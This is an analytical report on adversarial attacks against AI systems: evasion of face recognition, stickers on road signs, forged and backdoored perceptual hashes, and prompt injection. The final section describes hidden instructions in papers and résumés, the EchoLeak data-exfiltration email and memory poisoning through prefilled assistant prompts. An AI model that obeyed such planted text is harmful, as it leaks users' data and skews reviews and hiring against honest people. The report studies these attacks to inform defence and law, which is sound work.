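Avoiding recognition is easier because any wrong identity will do. Even so, the younger man could not fool the smaller network until the team enlarged his frames to 10 per cent of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, since he was the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs.

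The last column counts only matches above a minimum confidence of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger. Such a threshold makes impersonation harder, but it also causes the system to reject some genuine users. With a threshold high enough to prevent every false acceptance, the larger network would have recognised genuine users only 41 per cent of the time.

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its internal workings. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The test was digital and used a version of the service that the team had trained on only ten people, so it does not show that printed glasses would have fooled the service in ordinary use.

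### Tests on current systems

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey forehead patch designed to fool ArcFace, a face-recognition model common in research. The researchers designed it using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned in response to about 10,000 queries. When ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of video frames. FaceNet, another model, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, failed in 92 to 99 per cent.

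The higher figure is probably due to how easily FaceNet is fooled. In a digital test, an unoptimised picture of someone else's forehead fooled FaceNet 68 per cent of the time and ArcFace only 6 per cent. Success rates per frame also overstate how well a person can hide from a camera that keeps filming. If the system fails on 65 per cent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it fails on ten in a row is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3 per cent. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real chance is higher, but the wearer still needs the patch to work nearly all the time.

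Someone who wants a face recognition system to report a false identity may need to fool it in only one frame of video. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) adapted a nineteenth-century theatre illusion, using an angled sheet of glass to reflect a second face from a tablet into the camera's view. The attack required no knowledge of the model. ArcFace accepted the blended face as another person in 33 per cent of frames, but 99 of 100 videos had at least one such frame. MagFace, a later model, accepted it in 0.6 per cent of frames, and nine videos had at least one.

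Those figures come from a loose threshold at which 5 per cent of strangers match. When the threshold let only 1 per cent of strangers match, ArcFace's rate fell to 14 per cent of frames and 81 videos, and no match was to the face on the tablet. The system had nearly always matched the attacker to a third person, so an attacker could not have chosen whom to impersonate. Fitzsimmons and Czajka also filmed faces on a laptop screen instead of live people. Their three liveness detectors, programs meant to tell a living face from a picture, accepted 80 to 95 per cent of the attack frames at full strength. But they also accepted 90 to 95 per cent of the unaltered faces on the laptop, which they should have rejected as pictures.

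Tests on commercial products are rarer. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues tried to fool a face recognition camera sold for access control. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths showing a pattern designed on three open models. In 125 trials, the camera failed to identify them 56 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for earlier patterns. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face does not explain the result. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that 3D-printed attacks got past four commercial anti-spoofing services and two access control systems.

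Kim and colleagues attacked CompareFaces, Amazon's face-matching service, with artificial images of faces. Each face looked like a different person from the target, often of another gender, but the service matched them. At the default threshold of 0.8, up to 93.9 per cent of attempts succeeded in the main test, and up to 99.2 per cent on a set of celebrity photographs. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest rates were 13.7 per cent in the main test and 41 per cent on the celebrity photographs. The attacker needed scores from Amazon for 100 image comparisons per target. Without those scores, success at the default threshold ranged from zero to 63 per cent, depending on the photographs and the type of face.

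The researchers then uploaded such faces, made from their own selfies, as profile pictures on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. The apps' live checks compared the researchers with the pictures and awarded verification badges. A romance fraudster could use the badge to make an invented face look genuine.

### Altered road signs

An officer can check a face match before acting on it, but a self-driving car that misses a stop sign may hit someone within seconds. Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that stickers on a real sign can make a network misread it. Their attack did not require tampering with the training data, as the sticker attack in *BadNets* did.

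Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this attack and two others on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs, and designed the stickers using openly available AI models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against one car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the attacks' inventors tried them on other research models.

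One likely reason is that three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. Stickers that hide a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect it. If they work with probability p at each of n independent moments,

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, stickers that work 90 per cent of the time hide it on only 35 per cent of approaches. A fake sign that fools the car 10 per cent of the time succeeds on 65 per cent of them. In their tests on real cars, Wang and colleagues only tried to hide signs, so their low success rate is little evidence of how well fakes work. They also drove at 5 mph in sunshine, which gave the cars plenty of time to detect the sign.

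Recognition networks are still easy to mislead. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 12 of 16 for networks given a new form of protective training. Some newer driving systems use models that combine images and language, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes printed patches as a major concern for these models too.

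Drivers who use sign recognition as an aid can still see the stop sign themselves. The danger grows as they stop watching the road, or when the car has no driver. If a public authority had approved such a car despite known weaknesses, a fatal crash, like a poisoned medical chatbot, could raise the question under Article 2 of whether the state had regulated the product adequately.

### Training against attacks and proving limits

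Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, shows the model attacked images while it learns. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, it is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ max loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), where no pixel in δᵢ exceeds ε in size

For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δᵢ that raises the loss most on each training image xᵢ. The developer then looks for parameters that keep the average loss small despite these changes, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the computer runs several steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of images and then updates the model on the altered images, so training takes several times as much computation.

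The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.3 per cent of attacked images correctly, while undefended models typically get almost every attacked image wrong. On unaltered images, the same defended model was correct 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best undefended model.

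Part of that gap comes from comparing models with different architectures. On unaltered images, the 98 defended models in this test were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models with the same or a similar design. A police force using a defended model would still get more false or missed matches every day, in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

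Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer used in training. Glasses change a few pixels a lot, while the standard test changes every pixel slightly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, tries several kinds of change on each model because testing only one kind can miss the model's worst failures.

Since adaptive attacks have broken so many published defences, some researchers prefer a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than

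R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change here means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. The proof rests on the fact that a small shift of the image barely changes which noisy copies the model is likely to see, so it can take only a limited number of votes from the winner.

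With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The attack on 10,000 pixels at the start of this section has a size of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the guarantee would not cover it. Glasses that altered 650 of those pixels by half the brightness range would make a change of size 0.5 × √650, or about 12.7. More noise extends the guarantee but makes faces harder to recognise. The system also has to estimate p from many noisy copies, so each face takes far more computing time, and the estimate still has a small chance of being wrong.

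Operators can make some attacks harder without changing the model. Kim and colleagues suggest returning only "match" or "no match", so that attackers would have no scores to learn from. They worry that this could conflict with rights to an explanation under EU law. An operator could avoid this conflict by giving the score to a person who faces a decision but not to anonymous users who send thousands of queries.

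### Do attackers need any of this?

Real attackers have simpler methods. A balaclava hides a face from any camera, a photograph of the owner may unlock a badly protected phone, and someone who wants to cause a crash can steal a stop sign. Known cases support this point. The people who tried to fool ID.me's identity checks used masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites studies in which people used high-quality make-up to pass for someone else. Even Sharif and colleagues found that glasses with random, unoptimised colours immediately prevented Face++ from recognising several images.

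They reply that a crude disguise attracts attention. A guard will stop someone in a rubber mask, and liveness checks catch most masks and photographs, but a person in odd glasses can pass the guard and later blame the computer. Likewise, drivers notice and report a missing stop sign, but they can still read one with a few stickers on it, so it may stay up for weeks.

This reply is convincing for a staffed airport gate but much less convincing for a camera that nobody watches. It also depends on the disguise looking normal, and Sharif and colleagues did not test whether bystanders would think it did. People would easily notice a forehead patch or a phone held in front of the mouth. The optimised attack is most useful to a criminal who has to fool both a human guard and a machine, or who wants to leave a record that points to a particular innocent person.

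### The wrong person arrested

The known wrongful arrests after face recognition searches arose from ordinary error and careless use, and there is no evidence that an evasion attack caused any of them. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen such arrests in the United States in recent years. In one case, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

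Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest in Kentucky in 2024 shows how police can fail to catch such an error. They suspected him of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit accuses the detective of relying on the face recognition match alone, although the department's policy treats matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026. The judge held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion.

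Large databases make false matches likely even when the system is accurate. If police compare one image with a million photographs, and the system wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers, they should expect about ten false matches. If the culprit is not in the database, every match is false.

In Europe, Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights would raise a similar question. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that reasonable suspicion requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. A match from a system that produces ten false matches per search would probably not meet that test on its own. Article 5 also gives suspects the right to be brought promptly before a judge, and gives anyone detained in breach of the article a right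 to compensation.

An impersonation attack could frame someone who was never near the scene. An officer who looks at the picture should catch most such attacks, because the attacker need not resemble the target. In Sharif's experiment, the network misidentified a 41-year-old man as Milla Jovovich, a mistake no attentive officer would have made. Ordinary false matches are harder to catch by eye because the system tends to return people who look alike. A visual check may therefore protect people better against a rare, sophisticated attack than against common errors.

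If the case goes to trial, Article 6 requires that the defence be able to challenge the evidence effectively. The defence would need the original footage, the other candidates the system returned, the score and the threshold. An expert would probably also need to run the model to show that a pattern on someone's glasses had caused the match, but the manufacturer may want to keep the model secret. Guilty defendants can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that someone impersonated them. A court can resolve such claims more easily when the prosecution has evidence besides the match, such as phone records or a witness.

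### The watched person missed

Some people hide from face recognition to protect their privacy, but a violent man may do so to reach his former partner. Suppose a court has ordered him to stay away from her, and the police rely on a camera at the entrance to her building to warn them if he arrives. He walks in wearing glasses with a pattern printed on the frames that fools the system. The system fails to identify him, so the police get no warning and don't come.

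Her claim would rest on Article 2 if her life was in danger. The "security of person" in Article 5 would not help her much, because the Court reads it mainly as protection against arbitrary detention. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Court held that the state's duty under Article 2 to act on foreseeable dangers can require police to protect an identified person whose life is at real and immediate risk. Police may use a camera as part of that protection, but they would find it hard to justify relying on it alone if they knew that cheap disguises could defeat it.

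Re-identification, which tracks a person from one camera to the next, may be even easier to fool. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), adversarial patches cut the score on a common measure of re-identification performance from 72 to 0.4 per cent in black-box tests on benchmark images. Face recognition can miss even unaltered faces. In Fitzsimmons and Czajka's study, MagFace, the model that best resisted false matches, failed to recognise 15 per cent of them. The police could lower the match threshold to catch more people in disguise, but they would then stop more strangers at the woman's door.

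## Innocent images made to match a list of illegal photographs

An officer who doubts a face match can compare the two faces, but a match between someone's holiday photograph and a list of child sexual abuse images is harder to check, because the list is secret and possessing the originals is a crime. In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, for such matches. Within two weeks, programmers had made pictures that the system matched to quite different ones.

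### How a photograph becomes a code

A hash function turns a file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Companies can search for known illegal images by comparing hashes, without sharing the images. A cryptographic hash, the type used to check software downloads, changes completely if one pixel changes, so it recognises only exact copies. A perceptual hash function gives similar hashes to pictures that look alike, so a resized or cropped copy still matches.

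Apple's version, NeuralHash, uses a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe its steps. The software shrinks the photograph to 360 by 360 pixels, and the network turns it into a list of 128 numbers, z, that represent its visual features. Apple trained the network to give an edited copy nearly the same features as its original, and to give different pictures different features. The software then converts z into 96 bits:

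hᵢ = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, otherwise 0 (for i = 1 to 96)

Each bᵢ is a fixed list of 128 numbers that defines a plane through the space of possible features, and the bit records which side of the plane the picture falls on. Many scanners flag a picture if its code is close enough to one on the list, but Apple's design required all 96 bits to match.

Accidental matches happen because unrelated photographs can share the features that NeuralHash measures. Apple reported three in a test on 100 million ordinary photographs. If NeuralHash assigned its 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible codes at random, a photograph's chance of matching any of a million listed images would be about 10⁻²³, and accidental matches would practically never happen.

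### Why forged matches are possible

Someone trying to forge a match with a cryptographic hash can only guess, because a near miss doesn't show what to change next. With a learned hash, each of the 96 values bᵢ · z changes smoothly as the pixels change. An attacker who has the network can calculate its gradient, as in the attacks on face recognition, and adjust the picture until z falls on the right side of every plane. The attacker can change 388,800 colour values and has to match only 96 bits, so small changes are usually enough. The same smoothness lets a cropped copy keep its code, so a developer cannot remove it without defeating the purpose of the hash.

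Apple had already shipped the network in its operating systems, and programmers extracted it in August 2021. They published forged matches almost at once. Struppek and colleagues then tested the weakness systematically, using photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. They put the codes of 20,580 dog pictures on a list, took 10,000 unrelated photographs and tried to alter each one so that its code matched the nearest code on the list. They succeeded with 90.81 per cent of the photographs. The altered pictures averaged 0.96 on a measure of similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, although some had visible patches of colour. One of the altered pictures showed a protest march.

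An attacker who has the network can check each forgery before sending it, so the 9 per cent that fail hardly matter. Finding the codes to match is harder, since Apple planned to store the list on phones in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues point out that a criminal could calculate codes from illegal images they already have, and that a government might have access to the list itself.

### From chance to targeting

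Suppose a scanner wrongly matches one innocent image in a million, and people share a billion images a day:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 false flags a day

Even before anyone attacks the system, the proportion of flags that are correct depends on how many listed images people share. If people share 1,000 a day and the scanner finds 900 of them, while also flagging 1,000 innocent images, then 900 of its 1,900 flags are correct, or 47 per cent. If people share only 100 listed images and it finds 90, with the same number of false flags, the proportion falls to 8 per cent.

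Apple's main protection against such errors was a threshold of about 30 matches, below which it planned to take no action against an account. At the rate above, an account with 100,000 photographs would have 0.1 false matches on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be below 1 in 10⁶⁰. Errors are not fully independent, because twenty shots of the same scene may share a code, but the threshold still almost rules out accidental accusations.

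The 30-match threshold does much less against an attacker, who can make 30 forgeries and send them all to one person. The average error rate no longer describes that person's risk. Apple anticipated this and added two further checks. Its servers would run a second, secret hash on the matched pictures, and an employee would look at small copies of them before the company closed the account and reported its owner.

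| Safeguard | Against accidental matches | Against forged matches |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of about 30 | Very strong | Weak, because the attacker can send more pictures |
| Second, secret hash | Strong | Probably strong while the hash stays secret |
| Human review | Strong | Strong for a picture of a cat, weaker for legal pornography or when reviewers are overloaded |

Struppek and colleagues attacked only NeuralHash, so their success rate does not measure an Apple customer's chance of being framed. That chance was probably small with all three safeguards in place. A service that reported people after a single match, without review, would be far more dangerous.

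A government could also use forgeries for surveillance. Struppek and colleagues describe how it could alter popular protest pictures to match the list and spread them on social media. People who saved the pictures would trigger flags, and anyone with access to the flags could identify likely supporters.

Apple postponed its plan in September 2021. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). The company later said that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new openings and could lead to bulk surveillance.

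### A hash with a hidden second purpose

Apple had promised to use only codes that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied, so that no single government could add a political picture to the list. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) showed that checking the list would not be enough if the attacker supplied the model that computes the codes.

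Researchers trained one network to do two tasks. It recognises copies of listed images, and it also gives new photographs of one chosen person a code close to that of a particular image on the list. That image can look like any other illegal picture, so an auditor would have no reason to remove it. Once it is on the list, the system flags photographs of the target as if they were copies of it. The model resembles one with a backdoor triggered by that person's face.

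The network identified the target 67 per cent of the time and remained as good at finding copies as a network trained only for that. If each photograph had an independent 67 per cent chance, someone who shared five would almost certainly be caught at least once:

1 − 0.33⁵ ≈ 99.6 per cent

The network did not react to faces in general or recognise other people, so an auditor who tested it on ordinary portraits would see nothing unusual.

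This was a laboratory result, and it depends on an attacker who can provide the model, add an image to the list and see the flagged pictures unencrypted. Jain and colleagues consider this realistic because proposed laws would let official bodies supply detection tools and keep the database. Apple's plan fits the scenario less well, since the company built its own model. The experiment means that outsiders would find it very hard to verify a promise to search only for abuse images, even if they could inspect every image on the list. They would also need to know who trained the model and on what data, and be able to confirm that phones run that version.

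### The European dispute

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", that could have required services to scan private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones that only the sender and recipient can read. Services would have to check encrypted messages on the user's own device before encryption, as Apple had planned to do with photographs. This is called client-side scanning.

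Child-protection organisations argue that there is too much abuse material to detect without automation. The US clearing house for child exploitation received more than 21 million reports in 2020. ECLAG and DOT Europe (2026), a child-rights coalition and an association of internet companies, say the current technology is well established after more than a decade of use and preserves privacy. Finding known images matters to victims as well as to the police, because each new copy exposes the same child again.

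Many security researchers disagree. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports that by 1 December, 594 had signed an open letter against proposals they believe could permit indiscriminate scanning. An earlier letter, which Breyer (2025) quotes in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, warned that no algorithm can find previously unknown abuse images without making many errors.

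The two sides are partly discussing different technologies. The decade of experience that ECLAG and DOT Europe cite comes largely from matching known images on company servers, where outsiders cannot easily extract the model. The researchers' technical objections are most convincing against client-side scanning, which puts the model on users' devices, where any attacker can get it, and against software that judges new images or detects grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual abuse). Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, proposes that the law treat known and new material separately and prohibit anyone from deploying detection of new material without a credible plan for validating it. But accurate matching would not settle the political question of whether companies may search the messages of people who are not under suspicion.

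A temporary EU law had allowed companies to scan voluntarily. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, and the law lapsed on 3 April. Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), a statement by 247 organisations, predicted devastating consequences for children. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, so the immediate effect was smaller than the statement implied. In July the EU restored the legal basis until 3 April 2028, without extending it to end-to-end encrypted messages.

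Negotiations on a permanent law were still deadlocked in December. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, then proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The seventh round of talks ended without agreement, according to *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*, published by the Belgian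 broadcaster BRF on 9 December.

### Private life, innocence and remedy

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights supports claims both for and against scanning. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Finnish law gave police no way to identify the person who had placed a sexual advertisement in a 12-year-old boy's name. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it held that a duty to decrypt messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for every user. Neither judgment covers scanning pictures before they are encrypted. A government that ordered such scanning would have to justify the interference with everyone's correspondence. Voluntary scanning by a company would raise the less direct question of whether the state had protected the company's users.

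The codes themselves reveal something about private photographs. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to from its NeuralHash code alone. It was right 4.34 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. A single code reveals little, but the codes of a whole photo library could indicate what its owner tends to photograph.

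Under Article 6, everyone charged with a crime is presumed innocent until proved guilty. Someone whose image is flagged has not yet been charged, so they may lose an account or have the police search their home before this protection strictly applies. No one is known to have used forged codes to frame a person, but cruder methods have already brought innocent people to prosecutors' attention. Wilde reports that in 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations into people who had done nothing wrong. Criminals had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material, which automated systems then detected. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it, and only 13 prosecutors handle this work.

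Those victims needed evidence that someone else had posted genuine abuse images. The victim of a forged match should have an easier defence because the picture is harmless, but only if someone looks at it. Being cleared by the police may not be enough. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. In that case, Google's software had assessed a new image rather than matched a hash.

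An effective remedy under Article 13 would need to cover the company's decision as well as the criminal case. The most useful safeguard against forgery would be to have an authorised person compare the flagged picture with the listed original before the company closes an account or sends a report. That comparison takes seconds and would expose a protest photograph that had been made to match the list. It would not show why a model with a hidden purpose had picked out one person's face, so an independent expert would also need access to the model and to the pattern of what it flags.

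## Hidden instructions in documents that AI systems read

An ordinary sentence in a document may be enough to mislead a language model, whereas making a photograph match a listed image requires calculating which pixels to change. People have hidden such sentences in scientific papers, job applications, web links and court filings, usually to gain an advantage over others.

### One stream of text

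A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. Suppose an employer's software asks a model to assess a job applicant. The software joins the developer's instructions d, the recruiter's request u and the applicant's résumé r:

input = d ∥ u ∥ r

The symbol ∥ means "followed by". The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the whole sequence, and that calculation does not restrict commands to d and u. A sentence in r that reads like a command can therefore change the answer.

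Developers try to separate the parts of a model's input by putting special markers between them and training the model to give priority to the developer and the user. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, notes that planted instructions work better when they imitate such markers. Programmers can avoid a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that free-form language allows no such strict check.

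In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, typically to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants the instruction in a web page, email or file, and the user does not know it is there. Unlike a false claim on a web page, a planted instruction can change what the model does with everything else it reads.

### Papers that asked for praise

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some of them now use chatbots to help. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had used white or microscopic text to hide instructions to these chatbots in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden instructions. In ten, the instruction was to write a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three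 contained an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number may be higher, since authors could have removed the text before posting their papers publicly.

In one experiment that Lin cites, planted text raised the average score in AI reviews from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own brief test, hidden instructions had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for critical comments, so the effect depends partly on how a reviewer words the prompt. Lin did not trace how reviewers handled the 18 papers, so it is unclear whether any of these attempts worked.

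One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke a ban on AI. Lin answers that an author setting a real trap would request something recognisable and useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. Lin's answer is persuasive, but reviewers also face confusing rules. Among 100 leading medical journals, 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance.

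Authors can also influence an AI review by rewording a paper's visible text, which a search for white text would not detect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of papers, without changing the science or knowing which model would review them. When the original AI review had recommended rejection, the rewording succeeded more than half the time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes another study in which rewriting whole papers raised their review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

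### An email that could make an assistant disclose files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal internal data by sending a single email. The company named the flaw EchoLeak.

The email contained instructions written to look like ordinary business, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed them. The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about their work, the software could retrieve the email and internal documents and add them to the model's input. The planted text then led the model to include confidential details in its answer, in a form that made the application automatically send those details to an outside server.

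Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

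EchoLeak is one of several similar flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot that worked similarly but needed the user to click a link. It was fixed in July 2024. In June 2025 researchers reported a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. The data left from the service's own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have noticed. ShadowLeak was fixed in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against the public.

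An assistant with such a flaw, like an agent with a planted backdoor, could expose a social services department's files and so engage Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of that article because a public hospital had not adequately protected a patient's records against unauthorised access. A client of the department could make a similar argument, but only after learning of the leak.

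### Instructions that stay in memory

Some assistants save notes about a user and reload them in later conversations. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a proposal for protecting such systems, writes the input at the start of a session as

C₀ = W ∥ u

where W is the saved memory and u the user's new request. Memory poisoning means planting text in W. An ordinary prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends, but a planted note can affect an unrelated conversation weeks later, as O'Flaherty (2026) explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

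Microsoft (2026) documented the practice outside the laboratory in February. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of examining links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different such requests from 31 real companies, including health, finance and legal businesses. Some of the tools for making the buttons were free.

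These buttons share features of direct and indirect injection. The company writes the text, but the AI system receives it as if the user had typed it, so a defence that treats only retrieved documents as untrusted would let it through.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how often they changed anyone's advice. The effect varied between assistants, and some attempts had stopped working by the time the report came out. The report's example of a business owner steered into cryptocurrency is hypothetical. Still, a patient who once clicked a button on a clinic's website could later get advice that favours the clinic, with no sign of why. Many assistants let users view and delete saved notes, which makes this kind of poisoning much easier to undo than the poisoning of training data.

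### Job applicants

The largest count of hidden text in real documents comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector searched for text too small or faint for a person to see, then used a language model to check whether it was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent.

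More than 90 per cent of these résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills. Applicants also used hidden keywords on older software, and they are not prompt injection in the strict sense because they contain no instructions. The study's percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions.

Zhang and colleagues describe 1 per cent as a conservative minimum, but their evidence does not establish that. In a manual check, about 14 per cent of the detector's flags were wrong, which lowers the estimate. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that had passed two detectors, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 2 per cent, so the true figure may be much higher.

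In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how hidden text affected the ranking of invented applicants for an IT support post. They did not measure whether it helped anyone get a job. Two models each ranked résumés in pools of ten. In some pools all ten applicants had five years of experience, and in others five had ten years and five had five. The table shows what happened when one applicant added a sentence instructing the model to rank them above everyone else.

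| Applicant who added the command | Model | Moved up at least one place | Average gain in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.4% | 4.1 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 2.4 |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.2% | 6.5 |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 2.6 |
| More experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.0% | 2.0 |
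| More experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 1.0 |

On DeepSeek, a sentence that only praised the applicant worked as well as a command when all ten applicants were equal, but on GPT-4o-mini it moved applicants up only 7.4 per cent of the time.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker applicants can occasionally overtake stronger ones, but their DeepSeek result looks worse. If the model ranks all five experienced applicants first, the other five have an average rank of 8, and a gain of 6.5 places moves one of them to about 1.5. So on average, the command put a less experienced applicant at or near the top.

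The benefit shrank as more applicants cheated, and on DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80 per cent did. This does not mean that honest applicants were safe, because every place one person gains is a place someone else loses. If eight of ten applicants cheat and gain half a place each, the two honest ones lose

(8 × 0.5) / 2 = 2 places each

The reported results do not cover what happened to them. The experiment also covered only one job and two models that are no longer among the strongest. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models on résumé screening, and some attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

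An honest applicant who loses a place this way has been treated unfairly, but discrimination law may not help, since the advantage didn't depend on ethnicity or sex. The applicant's case is somewhat stronger for government jobs, because Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens access to public service on general terms of equality. An agency that let hidden text determine its shortlist would struggle to meet that standard.

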